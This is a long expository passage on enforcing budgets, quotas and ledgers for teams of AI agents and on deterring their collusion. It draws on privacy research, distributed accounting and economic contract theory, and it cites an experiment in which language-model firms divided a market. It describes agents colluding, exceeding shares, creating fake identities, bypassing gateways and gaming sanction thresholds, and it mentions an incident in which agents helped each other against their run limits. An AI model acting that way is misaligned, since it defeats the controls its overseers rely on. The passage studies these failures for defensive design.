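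Now suppose ten analysts each have a separate budget of 0.5 and pool their answers. If the hospital adds independent noise to each answer, the probabilities multiply, and so do their ratios. The combined ratio is at most (e^0.5)^10 = e^5, or about 148, so the group could become up to 99.3% sure. In general, *k* analysts with a budget of ε each can have a combined loss of up to *k* × ε. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) calls this result the Basic Composition Theorem. Intuitively, the independent noise tends to average out when analysts compare answers to the same question.

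With a single budget of 0.5 for the whole dataset, the hospital adds up the losses from all the analysts' questions and refuses any question that would take the total above 0.5. Pooling their answers gives the analysts no extra advantage, because the limit already covers all the answers together and further calculation can't increase the loss. But if ten analysts share the budget equally, each gets only 0.05, which makes their answers much noisier and so less accurate.

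*PSI (Ψ)* (2016), a design for sharing research data, gives a full budget to each analyst whom the data's owner trusts not to collude and a single shared budget to untrusted analysts.

### When losses grow more slowly

Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, studies an AI service that looks up passages in a customer's documents and gives each account its own privacy budget. If the system allows a small failure probability, the provable privacy loss can grow roughly with the square root of the number of colluding accounts. With a budget of 1 per account, Burnat puts the loss at about 3.16 for ten colluding accounts and 7.07 for fifty.

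These figures are √10 and √50, and they leave out a second term in Burnat's upper bound. With δ at one in a million, as in Burnat's example, the full bound is about 3.9 for ten accounts and 10.7 for fifty. With or without that term, the total rises as more accounts join.

A system can also add noise so that colluders gain nothing by sharing their answers. In Zhang and He (2023)'s system DProvDB, Alice has a privacy budget of 0.5 and Bob has 0.3. The system creates one noisy summary for Alice and adds more noise to that summary for Bob. Alice learns nothing new from Bob's copy, so their combined privacy loss is 0.5 instead of 0.8. DProvDB also sets limits for each analyst, for each summary and for the whole database, and it answers a question only if all three allow it. The same method can't work for money, because payments of 500 and 300 always add up to 800.

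### Advertisers that share what they learn

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, is developing a way for advertisers to measure how many people buy something after seeing an ad, without tracking each person. In the original design, a browser keeps a separate privacy budget for each advertiser and each period, such as a week. *Cookie Monster* (2024), which introduced the budgeting method, gives a general bound on privacy loss when advertisers collude, equal to twice the sum of their budgets.

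*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that separate budgets can fail even without collusion. One advertiser's results can influence which ads people see next, and therefore the data that other advertisers measure. Adding a shared budget to the separate budgets creates another leak. If other advertisers ask more questions when a private number is high, a newcomer can learn something about that number from whether the shared budget has run out.

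They therefore base the privacy guarantee on the shared budget alone and retain the separate budgets to keep the measurements useful. A limit on a company account has a similar side effect. A payment agent that is refused can infer that other agents have been spending, so agents could use refusals as signals even without a message channel.

### When one agent uses up the shared limit

A shared limit lets a few agents block everyone else. In the purchasing department, two payment agents could use up the account's 1,500 early in the morning, and no other supplier would get paid that day. The head of purchasing can reduce this risk by giving each agent a quota *q* within the account limit *B*. If *c* agents misbehave, at least *B* − *c* × *q* remains for the others.

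| Quota per payment agent | Left if one agent misbehaves | Left if two misbehave |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 700 | 800 | 100 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

With quotas of 500, each of the three agents can always use its share. But as *Global Coherence* (2026) points out for quotas of this kind, a busy agent can't borrow what another leaves unused. Quotas of 700 give more flexibility but less protection. Privacy research has the same difficulty. Tholoniat and colleagues cite work by Pujol and colleagues that balances how useful a shared budget is to different analysts, but doesn't guarantee any one analyst useful answers.

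Quotas per agent also fail if an attacker can create more agents, because three identities with quotas of 500 can exhaust the account. On the web, identities are only domain names. With the budgets Tholoniat and colleagues tested, a malicious site could redirect a visitor through eight fake shops and use up the browser's privacy budget in one visit.

Tholoniat and colleagues therefore tie spending to what users do. Each site that shows ads has one quota, and each site where people buy things has another. A single user action, such as a click, can open quotas for only two or three sites. They used real advertising data covering 1.4 million devices to simulate attacks and measured the median error in honest advertisers' results.

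| Design | Limits total privacy loss? | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Separate budgets | No | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Shared budget | Yes | 5.2% | 48.5% |
| Shared budget with quotas | Yes | 5.2% | 5.5% |

An attacker that knew every device's remaining quotas raised the error in the last row to 28.6%, though real attackers are unlikely to know this much. The error also depended on the size of the quota for sites showing ads. It was 14.0% at a quarter of the default quota, even without an attack, and 20.1% at two and a half times the default under the ordinary attack. The draft standard has since adopted the design.

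A dishonest buyer could use false complaints to remove capacity that honest agents need. To make this expensive, Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to give a buyer capacity towards honest agents only after the buyer has paid an honest seller and rated the service positively. If a path can have at most *H* arrows, attackers can remove at most *H* − 1 units of capacity between honest agents for each unit of money they pay to honest sellers.

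### Harms that a budget can't cap

A budget limits harm only if each unit of use can do limited harm. If one unit does at most *h* harm, a budget of *B* units allows at most *B* × *h*. For money, *h* is the amount lost, and for deletions, it is the value of the most important file. Suppose a folder holds 10,000 temporary files and the only copy of the supplier register. A budget of ten deletions protects nearly all the files, but an agent can still delete the register. The head of purchasing could keep a backup to make the loss less serious, or forbid agents to delete that file.

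Some combinations use very little of each resource. Smaller budgets would reduce a payment to an invented supplier but not prevent it. Matching someone's salary to their illness may take only one payroll record and one medical record. To prevent either, the head of purchasing needs to remove a permission or use a rule on combinations, such as composition closure.

Even a suitable budget can be enforced too late. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent that buys extra cloud computing when it detects a problem, and the cost becomes visible only after the agent has exceeded its budget. Ordinary software often stops a program after it crosses a limit, but by then an agent may have spent the money or done something irreversible. Foster argues for systems that predict use and intervene beforehand. Predicting use is easy for a payment of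 known size and harder for a computing job that may run longer than expected.

Budgets suit quantities that software can count in advance and where a small amount of misuse is tolerable.

| Quantity | Where to attach the budget | When to use a prohibition instead |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The account, by day and by month | The payment would be illegal at any size |
| Deletions | A folder or database with backups | No other copy exists |
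| Records read | The dataset, across all readers | One record is enough to do harm, such as a password |
| Computing time | The whole project, including sub-agents and successors | The computation is itself an attack |

A prohibition is a limit of zero, and it too can belong to an agent or to a resource. If the head of purchasing forbids only the record agent to change a registered supplier's bank details, another agent with write access to the register could still change them. If the register's software rejects such changes from every agent, adding agents doesn't get around the prohibition.

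## How can agents that act at the same time keep to a shared budget?

Suppose a team of agents has 10 units left in a shared budget, and two of them check the balance at the same moment. Each sees 10 units and spends 6, which is within the limit, but together they spend 12. *Global Coherence* states the general result that whenever two or more agents share a budget of at least one unit, two of them can each spend an amount that is valid given the balance they saw and together exceed the budget.

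The proof is short, since both agents can spend the whole budget. Database researchers call a rule invariant-confluent if separate changes that each satisfy it still satisfy it when combined. A shared spending limit is not invariant-confluent. The purchasing department's account limit of 1,500 has the same weakness. If all three payment agents check the day's total before any of them has paid, each can pay out 1,000. The account then loses 3,000, as much as it would with no account limit.

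### Showing agents the running total

Telling every agent how much of the budget remains may not be enough. *Global Coherence* reports an experiment on TeamBench, a benchmark that divides each task among a planner, an executor that runs commands and a verifier that checks the result. In one task, the whole team shares a budget of 20 commands. The experiment varied how the budget was handled and kept the model, prompts and tools the same.

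| Arrangement (five runs each) | Runs that exceeded the limit | Commands per run |
|---|---:|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 | 57–72 |
| Team that sees the live count | 4 | Median 29 |
| Software refuses every command after the 20th | 0 | 20 |
| Fixed quotas: 14 for the executor, 6 for the verifier | 0 | At most 20 |

Agents that could see the count used fewer commands than ordinary teams, whose median was 70, but they rarely stayed within the limit. Most of the excess must have come from agents that kept going after the count showed that nothing was left. If three agents had each checked the count before every command and stopped at 20, simultaneous commands could have taken them to 22 at most.

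The zeros in the last two rows are unsurprising, because software that refuses the 21st command will always stop a team at 20. The teams still got their work done, which is more informative. The average score for partial progress on this task was 0.874 with the refusing software and 0.860 without it. Teams with quotas scored 0.960, but this doesn't show that quotas are better, because the refusing software also enforced a separate check on the verifier's sign-off. With one model and five runs per arrangement, small differences mean little. The agents had no instruction to collude, so the experiment measures how well cooperative agents respect a limit they can see.

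### A ledger or quotas

The software that refused the 21st command is a ledger, a single program that keeps the count for all the agents. When two agents each ask for 6 of the remaining 10, the ledger approves whichever request it handles first, subtracts 6 and refuses the other. It must check and subtract in one uninterrupted step, or it could check both requests against the same 10 and approve both.

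The ledger also has to store the exact balance. *Global Coherence* gives the example of a ledger that records only whether any commands are left. That record is the same whether the balance is 10 or 1, so it can't show whether enough commands are left for a request for 5. The ledger can safely approve only requests for a single command.

A ledger lets any agent use whatever remains of the budget, but every agent must reach it before spending. If the ledger or an agent's connection to it fails, the agent has to wait. Each request also takes time, which matters more for thousands of small purchases than for a few invoices.

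Escrow quotas avoid this by dividing the budget in advance. Each agent *i* gets a share *B*ᵢ, and the shares add up to the budget *B*. If two agents get 5 each, neither needs to know what the other is doing, and their total can't exceed 10. But neither can spend 6, even if the other has nothing to buy.

In the purchasing department, giving each of the three payment agents a quota of 500 would enforce the account's limit of 1,500 without a ledger. Quotas of 700 would let the agents spend 2,100 in total, so the department would also need a ledger to keep them within the limit.

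### Dividing a parent's budget

Quotas are harder to set when an orchestrator starts sub-agents as it goes along. *Agent Contracts* applies a conservation rule to this case. For every resource *r*, such as money, tokens or web searches, the total that all agents consume must not exceed the budget:

Σⱼ *c*ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ ≤ *B*⁽ʳ⁾,

where *c*ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ is the amount of resource *r* that agent *j* uses. To keep to this rule, the orchestrator never hands out shares that add up to more than its own budget. Sub-agents that start their own sub-agents must do the same.

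The orchestrator holds back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the budget, for unexpected use. It can divide the rest equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each task, or according to what the sub-agents request, with a cap on each request. Suppose it has 1,000 units, holds back 100, and estimates the difficulties of three tasks as 1, 2 and 3. If it divides the rest in proportion to difficulty, the sub-agents get 150, 300 and 450. If the first finishes after using 100, its remaining 50 are added to the reserve, which then holds 150 for agents that need more.

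Dividing the budget correctly among agents doesn't prevent every overrun. A language model's provider usually reports a call's token count only after the call finishes, so a monitor can block an agent's next call but can't keep the current one within its share. If ten sub-agents each make one oversized call at the same time, all ten can exceed their shares before the monitor halts any of them.

*Agent Contracts* tests the conservation rule on a team that researches a topic, analyses the findings and writes a report. There were no violations across 50 topics, each with a total budget of 100,000 tokens. But this result concerns the shares that the orchestrator handed out, and an agent can use more than its share. In one run, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. If the other agents had received the remaining 60,000 and used all of it, the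 team would have consumed 116,000.

The three agents also worked one after another, each using the previous one's output. The experiment is therefore evidence that an orchestrator can divide a budget correctly and that a monitor can stop an agent after it overspends. It didn't test several agents drawing on one balance at once, or agents trying to get around their limits.

*Agent Contracts* reports a 90% saving in tokens from a separate test in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. On 70 programming problems, pairs with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds used an average of 3,461 tokens, while pairs with no token limit and up to six rounds used 34,606. The limited pairs solved 52.9% of the problems and the others 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The limited pairs were more efficient, but the saving isn't evidence that budgets prevent collusion,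 because a pair of agents can do harm with very few tokens.

### When a reply never arrives

Returning unused budget to a pool is risky when the software can't tell whether an agent used it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe how this can cause overspending even when the budget is divided correctly. For example, an orchestrator allowed two payments might assign one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a while, the controlling software assumes that A has failed and returns A's share to the pool. B uses that share, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments on a budget of two, although their shares never added up to more than two.

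Waiting longer before the refund doesn't solve this, because without a reply the software can't distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose reply is late.

Zhu and Wang treat each unit of budget as a credit with exactly one owner. Delegating a credit moves it from the parent to the child, so they can't both spend it. An agent can't convert credits for one resource into credits for another, such as unused web searches into money, unless an authorised rule allows it.

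To make a payment, an agent submits a proposal to trusted software, which then takes these steps:

1. It reserves enough of the agent's credits to cover the highest possible charge, and records the recipient, the action and a unique operation number.
2. Before sending anything, it marks the reserved credits as having an unknown outcome and signs a permit for this one operation.
3. It sends the request through a gateway, the only route to the payment service. The gateway checks the permit and accepts each operation at most once.
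4. It releases or deducts the credits only when it has proof of what happened.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because the software could crash between them. If it marks the credits first, a crash leaves some budget tied up unnecessarily. If it sends the request first, a payment could go through without any credits set aside for it.

The table shows what happens when an agent that starts with 10 credits proposes a payment of at most 6. The last three rows are alternative outcomes.

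| Event | Spendable | Reserved | Outcome unknown | Spent | Written off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The software reserves 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The software sends the request and the reply gets lost | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| *Ending 1:* a receipt shows a charge of 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| *Ending 2:* the gateway proves that no payment happened or can still happen | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
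| *Ending 3:* an administrator stops waiting for proof | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Every row adds up to 10. The full scheme has one more category, for credits in transit between agents. After the reply gets lost, the agent can spend only 4, however much time passes. If the software returned the 6 after a timeout, the agent could spend all 10 and the original payment could then go through, bringing total spending to 16.

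In the third ending, the 6 credits never become available again. If a receipt for 5 arrives later, the software records it but leaves all 6 written off. The company loses some of its budget for the task, but it can't overspend.

### Proof that nothing happened

A message that the gateway has no record of the payment isn't enough for the second ending, because the request might still be on its way. Each set of credits therefore carries a version number. The gateway raises the lowest version it will accept and then rejects any request with an older number, which Zhu and Wang call a fence. If the gateway hadn't accepted the request before the fence was in place, it never will, so the software can safely return the credits. If it had, the payment may still go through, so the credits stay unavailable.

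The gateway uses the operation number to recognize repeated messages. If the network delivers a request twice, the gateway finds the number in its records and returns the earlier result without paying again. It rejects a request that reuses the number with a different amount or recipient. A receipt that arrives twice likewise changes the balance only once.

Operation numbers alone can't protect a budget. Two agents could use different numbers to spend the same credit, and the gateway would treat the requests as separate payments. The rule that each credit has one owner prevents this.

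### When branches meet again

Delegation doesn't always form a tree. An orchestrator might give 4 credits to an agent that looks for suppliers and 3 to an agent that compares prices, then have a reviewer use both results. If both agents hand over all their credits unspent, the reviewer should have 7.

Two branches may report the same credits. If both agents hold a reference to the same 4 credits from the orchestrator, a program that adds their reported balances would give the reviewer 8 credits when only 4 exist. Zhu and Wang therefore require the software to trace where credits came from and reject any merger in which a credit appears twice. A valid merger removes the credits from both branches and gives them to the reviewer in a single step.

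Credits can't be merged while the outcome of their use is unknown. If the agent looking for suppliers had committed 3 of its 4 credits to a payment whose outcome was unknown, it could pass on only 1, and the reviewer would get 4 in total. Receiving another agent's work doesn't give the reviewer credits, because credits move only when the software transfers them.

### Why a broken network forces a choice

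Suppose two branches know that one credit remains and that neither owns it, and then the network between them fails. The company wants either branch to be able to spend the credit without waiting for the other, but it also wants the credit spent at most once. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can guarantee both.

The company wants either branch to be able to spend, so a branch must approve a request when it is the only one to receive one. If both branches receive requests, neither can see the other's, so each acts as if it were the only one. Both approve, and they spend the same credit twice. Letting the branches decide at random doesn't remove the problem, because both may still approve.

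Before the network fails, the company has to decide whether to divide the credits between branches or keep them in a central ledger. If it gives 6 of 10 credits to one branch and 4 to the other, both can keep working during the failure, but the second must refuse a payment of 5 even if the first isn't using its 6. If it keeps the credits in a central ledger, any branch that can't reach the ledger has to stop spending. Under either arrangement, agents can't gain extra budget by causing a network failure.

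### How well tested the scheme is

The proofs depend on nine assumptions. Agents may be malicious and may replay messages, request overlapping budgets or withhold notice that a task is finished. But the databases, the gateway and the programs that issue receipts must work correctly, and the gateway must be able to cap the charge for each action in advance.

Zhu and Wang used programs to explore the possible states of a limited version of the protocol. They also ran two processes with a shared protocol and made them crash at chosen points. Spending stayed within the budget in every sequence they tried, and the tests detected a deliberately faulty version that issued refunds after a timeout. The tests covered accounting software and involved no language model agents trying to overspend. No company has reported using the scheme.

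### Collusion within the budget

A correctly kept budget limits how much a group can spend, but the group can still spend the whole budget on the wrong thing. For example, the purchasing agents could send 1,500 a day to an invented supplier, and the ledger would still balance.

Zhu and Wang attach a purpose and permitted recipients to each credit, which can limit what a group buys. This blocks payments to the invented supplier if the head of purchasing permits only ten named suppliers, but not if she permits any registered supplier and the record agent has added the invented one to the register.

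Colluding agents may also be able to move their credits to whichever member can use them best. Suppose three payment agents each have a quota of 500 so that none can make a large payment. If the software grants transfers on request, two agents can pass their credits to the third, which can then pay 1,500 at once. The total stays within the shared budget, but the quotas no longer prevent large payments. To prevent this, the software would have to refuse such transfers or limit how many credits one agent may hold.

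A group can use up a budget without buying anything by proposing payments to a service that never confirms them, which leaves the credits in the "outcome unknown" column. Without individual quotas, honest agents could then have nothing to spend.

### Every route has to pass the check

These guarantees cover only spending that goes through the ledger or gateway. An agent that found the company's bank login could bypass both, and a fence wouldn't stop it because the bank doesn't check version numbers.

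A check can easily miss the relevant activity even when nobody is trying to avoid it, as happened in an early part of the TeamBench experiment. The check counted entries in a record that the task already limited, while the scoring counted commands. Teams ran between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20, and adding the check did not change how many teams passed. *Global Coherence* reports that an audit found the mismatch only after scoring.

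Counting every payment towards the shared limit is harder when agents have general tools, because an agent might pay through the payment tool, a shell command or a web browser. The safest arrangement is to keep the bank's credentials inside the gateway, so that no agent can pay in any other way. The head of purchasing can also compare the ledger with the bank's statement each day. A payment that appears only on the statement was made by a route the ledger doesn't cover, but by then the money has left the account.

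## Which delegation arrangements make collusion less attractive?

Permissions and budgets limit what a group of agents can do, whatever incentives its members have. Economists who study firms have instead designed contracts that leave the members of a group little to gain from colluding. Their models describe people, but the same structure appears when an orchestrator checks a sub-agent's work and reports on it.

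### Paying a supervisor to report honestly

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, revised and published in 1986) models an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. In his example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports to the principal, who can see that the parts arrived but not how good they are.

If the principal can see every payment within the organisation, she can get honest reports by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, because the supervisor then gains nothing by lying. The principal can then cut the worker's pay when the report mentions faults. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two do better by hiding the faults and sharing the gain. In this example the supervisor becomes useless, so the principal wouldn't hire one. Tirole notes one solution, which is to tie the supervisor's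 pay to something else the principal can observe that depends on quality, such as customer returns.

In the 1986 version, according to Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2020), in *Consulting collusive experts*, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. This makes it possible to reward evidence directly. Suppose a supplier charges the head of purchasing 1,000 for a job, and the approval agent finds proof that 700 is enough. If the agent hides the proof, the supplier gains 300 and can offer up to 300 for its silence. Secret payments are usually awkward to make, so let *k* be the share of their value that reaches the recipient. A reward *w* for the proof makes honest reporting pay if

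*w* ≥ *k* × 300.

If *k* = 1, the reward *w* has to be 300, which is everything the proof saves her. If *k* = 0.5, a reward of 150 is enough and she keeps the other 150. Penalties reduce the reward she needs to offer. If she detects hidden evidence with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *F*, the condition becomes *w* + *qF* ≥ *k* × 300. With *k* = 0.5, a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of 500, the reward only needs to be 50.

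She could also make the supplier's payment depend less on the report. The supplier would then have less to offer for a false report, but also less reason to keep its costs down. Tirole therefore expects organisations to use weaker incentives and more impersonal rules when their members might collude.

Rewarding an agent for evidence is risky if the agent can forge it. A language model can easily write a convincing report of an overcharge that never happened, so the head of purchasing should reward only evidence she can check, such as a competitor's published price.

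### Should the principal deal with both of them?

The principal can contract with both the supervisor and the worker, or with the supervisor alone, who then hires and pays the worker. The second arrangement resembles giving an orchestrator a budget and letting it hire its own sub-agents. Several economists have found conditions under which the principal loses nothing by delegating this way.

Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Collusion and Delegation*, find that central control is always at least as good as delegation when everyone can communicate freely with the principal. When communication is limited, the principal may have to offer everyone the same contract. Delegation can then do better because its structure treats the parties differently. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, study agents who work one after another, share information that the principal lacks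 and can't pay large penalties. They find that delegating to one of the agents is a best response to collusion under a wide range of conditions.

Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, prove that in their model a principal does exactly as well by delegating to the supervisor as she does under the best central contract. The worker knows his own cost, and the supervisor sees only an imperfect signal of it. A principal who deals with both can promise the worker more if he refuses to collude, but in this model the promise makes collusion more efficient. The supervisor normally distorts the collusive scheme to keep the worker's share down, and the resulting inefficiency helps the principal. A worker with a better alternative leaves the supervisor less room to do this. The principal therefore loses nothing by giving up direct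 contact with the worker.

The proof assumes only two possible costs and two possible clues, and either clue can occur with either cost. Mookherjee and colleagues report that Celik later found delegation does worse than having no supervisor when there are three costs and a different pattern of clues.

### Collusion before anyone accepts the job

In the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, the supervisor accepts the principal's contract before making a deal with the worker. Mookherjee and colleagues instead study intermediaries who already know the worker, as a contractor may know its subcontractors, so the two can decide together whether to take part. In this setting, the principal always does better by dealing with the worker directly and ignoring the intermediary than by delegating the contract to it.

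A simplified example shows why timing matters. The head of purchasing values a job at 100. The supplier's cost, which only the supplier knows, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

| Arrangement | Chance that the job gets done | Her expected gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| She offers the supplier 50 | 50% | 25 |
| An intermediary pays her 25 before it talks to the supplier, and she pays it 100 on delivery | 50% | 25 |
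| The intermediary can talk to the supplier first, and she pays it 50 on delivery | 25% | 12.50 |

In the last row, the intermediary offers the supplier only 25 and keeps the other 25. Fewer suppliers accept because the intermediary takes a profit on top of the supplier's, which economists call double marginalisation. An upfront fee lets the head of purchasing recover the intermediary's profit, but only if the intermediary commits before it knows whether the job will be profitable. If it can ask the supplier first, it turns down every job on which it would lose money, and the fee works like a lower price. Even if the intermediary knew in advance whether the cost was above or below 50, the head of purchasing's best expected gain from delegating would rise only to about 14.

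Which result applies to AI agents depends on how they find each other. An orchestrator that accepts a task and then starts a fresh sub-agent better fits the assumptions of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues. An orchestrator that regularly hires from the same marketplace can talk to potential sub-agents before it accepts a task, which is the case Mookherjee and colleagues describe.

They find that consulting an intermediary is still typically valuable if the principal also has her own contract with the worker. They also describe a modified form of delegation that does as well as the best central contract. The intermediary normally handles everything, but the worker may instead go to the principal and ask her to deal with each of them separately. Having this right is enough to improve the worker's bargaining position, so the worker never has to use it. For a team of agents, the equivalent would be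 a channel from each sub-agent to the human principal that the orchestrator can't block, together with terms on which the principal would deal with the sub-agent directly.

The principal may also be able to control what the intermediary knows. *Collusion and delegation under information control* (Asseyer, 2020) finds that delegation is then optimal if the intermediary has a large budget or the work is worth little. This assumption is realistic for AI agents because a company often controls what an orchestrator can read.

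In all these models of delegation, colluders can make binding side deals. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues call this a simplification that gives an upper bound on what collusion can achieve. Agents usually can't enforce a secret agreement in court, so they would need another reason to honor it.

### Fines in a simulated market

The theory assumes that the parties respond to rewards and penalties. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do. In each run, two agents acted as firms that could both make the same two products. Every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as the firms' combined output of it rose. The agents were told to maximise profit, saw recent market history and kept notes, but couldn't message each other. In an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, agents in this situation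 divided the market by each concentrating on one product.

The researchers compared three regimes. One had no rules against collusion. Another added a written ban on collusion to each agent's instructions, with no enforcement. The third used a governance graph, a public document that lists the statuses a firm can have and the events that move it from one status to another. Ordinary software watched the quantities for signs of market division and applied the sanctions:

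- A warning cost nothing.
- A fine took 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
- A suspension forced the firm's production to zero for a fixed number of rounds.

Firms could earn back their good standing. The researchers designed the penalties around the condition *pS* ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion in a round, *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction, and *S* is the expected loss from that sanction. If dividing the market brings a firm an extra 300 and the chance of a sanction is 60%, the expected loss from a sanction must be at least 500.

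Each regime had 90 runs, spread evenly over six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs rated 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

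The enforced rules lowered the mean collusion rating for all six combinations of models. The written ban made little difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it (3.60 versus 2.93). This is a concern for companies that rely on a prompt to prevent collusion.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction or other enforcement action, so the threat of punishment rarely prevented offences altogether. The agents also received a notice every round with their status, the possible penalties and advice on how to recover. They may have been following that advice instead of weighing the fines. A fourth regime with the same notices and no fines would have separated the two explanations.

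The ratings also measure how the firms divided the market, not what customers paid. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity produced, and each unit cost one firm 40 to make and the other 50. If each firm acted only in its own interest, the cheaper producer would make about 47 units and the other about 27, giving a price of about 63. Agents in the study often settled near 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other. That would count as severe on Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' scale, because each firm specialises far more than it would when acting only in its own interest. But customers would pay less, because the price would be 57.50. The fall in profits under enforcement doesn't show whether customers gained, since some of it may come from the fines.

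The software looked for the same kinds of concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to rate collusion, so the agents could improve their rating by avoiding what triggered a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and propose testing the rules with more firms and with firms that can talk to each other.

### Informers, audits and rotation

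Competition authorities have tools besides fines. Idowu and colleagues describe how to adapt these tools to AI agents, but they do not test any of the adaptations.

Leniency programmes give immunity to the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. The offer works by making each member doubt the others. Suppose two sellers' agents each gain 100 if both stay silent. If one confesses, it gets 0 and the other loses 400. If an agent believes its partner will confess with probability *x*, its expected gain from silence is 100 − 500*x*, so it should confess if *x* is above 20%. Idowu and colleagues recommend smaller benefits for later confessions, so that agents have a reason to confess early.

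An operator could reward agents for reporting collusion, or run agents whose only job is to report it. Either way, somebody has to verify the reports, because an agent could accuse an honest competitor, and colluders could take turns reporting each other to collect the rewards. Agents that coordinate tacitly may not report it, because they may not represent what they are doing as collusion.

Audits can follow a warning sign or happen at random. Random audits keep agents from saving their good behavior for when they expect a check. Idowu and colleagues also recommend that the team that trains agents to perform well shouldn't set the thresholds for detecting collusion, since a strict threshold could make its agents look worse.

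Rotation weakens the trust that colluders need. Tirole argues that long relationships help people enforce secret deals, which he says is why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Idowu and colleagues suggest periodically changing agents' partners, model versions and overseers. For example, the head of purchasing could assign a different approval agent to each batch of invoices. She would also have to stop the old agent from leaving notes for the new one, which is how a project passed from one agent to the next in the OpenAI incident.

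### Copies, new names and penalties without force

These measures are weaker when the agents are copies of one model. The leniency calculation assumes that the partner chooses independently, but two copies with similar information will often choose alike. An agent that stays silent therefore has reason to expect its copy to stay silent too, and *x* may never reach 20%. If the model is inclined to confess, both copies probably will, with or without a reward. Replacing one copy with another also changes little, because the replacement is likely to find the same opportunities and respond in the same way.

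Copies of a model may also favour each other. Mookherjee and colleagues find that a principal who deals with both an intermediary and a worker does worse if the intermediary cares about the worker's payoff, because the two then collude more easily. Nobody has shown that copies generally care about each other in this sense, but many agents in the OpenAI incident did help each other freely.

The evidence is mixed on whether using different models reduces collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite a study in which it did so between pricing agents, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no such benefit. Without rules, their mixed pairs had an average rating of 3.22 and their same-model pairs 2.98. They tested only three models, so diversity may still reduce collusion elsewhere, but on this evidence it is a poor substitute for enforcement.

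Cheap identities reduce *S*. If an agent can abandon its name and return under a new one for 5, a fine of 500 costs it at most 5, and its record of past offences disappears. An operator can restore the penalty by requiring a deposit of 500 before an agent may trade, or by charging the fine to the company that runs the agent. Charging the company makes sense when sellers' agents fix prices, because the company profits from the collusion and can change or replace its agents, but not in the purchasing department, where the company is the victim.

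A fine charged to the agent itself matters only if training or instructions lead the model to act as though it did, because the money isn't the agent's in any ordinary sense. Agents in the market experiment were told to maximise profit, so a fine was at least relevant to their task. Agents with another goal might ignore it, and some agents in the OpenAI incident risked ending their own runs to get information for others.

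Suspending an agent, closing its message channel or taking away a tool restricts what it can do, regardless of what it wants. If the head of purchasing removes the record agent's access to the register, the agent can't add another supplier, even if it doesn't value that access. The sanction can still come too late, since she has to detect the first fraud before she can prevent a second. She also has to know which agent to suspend, and the records may not show whether any of them colluded.
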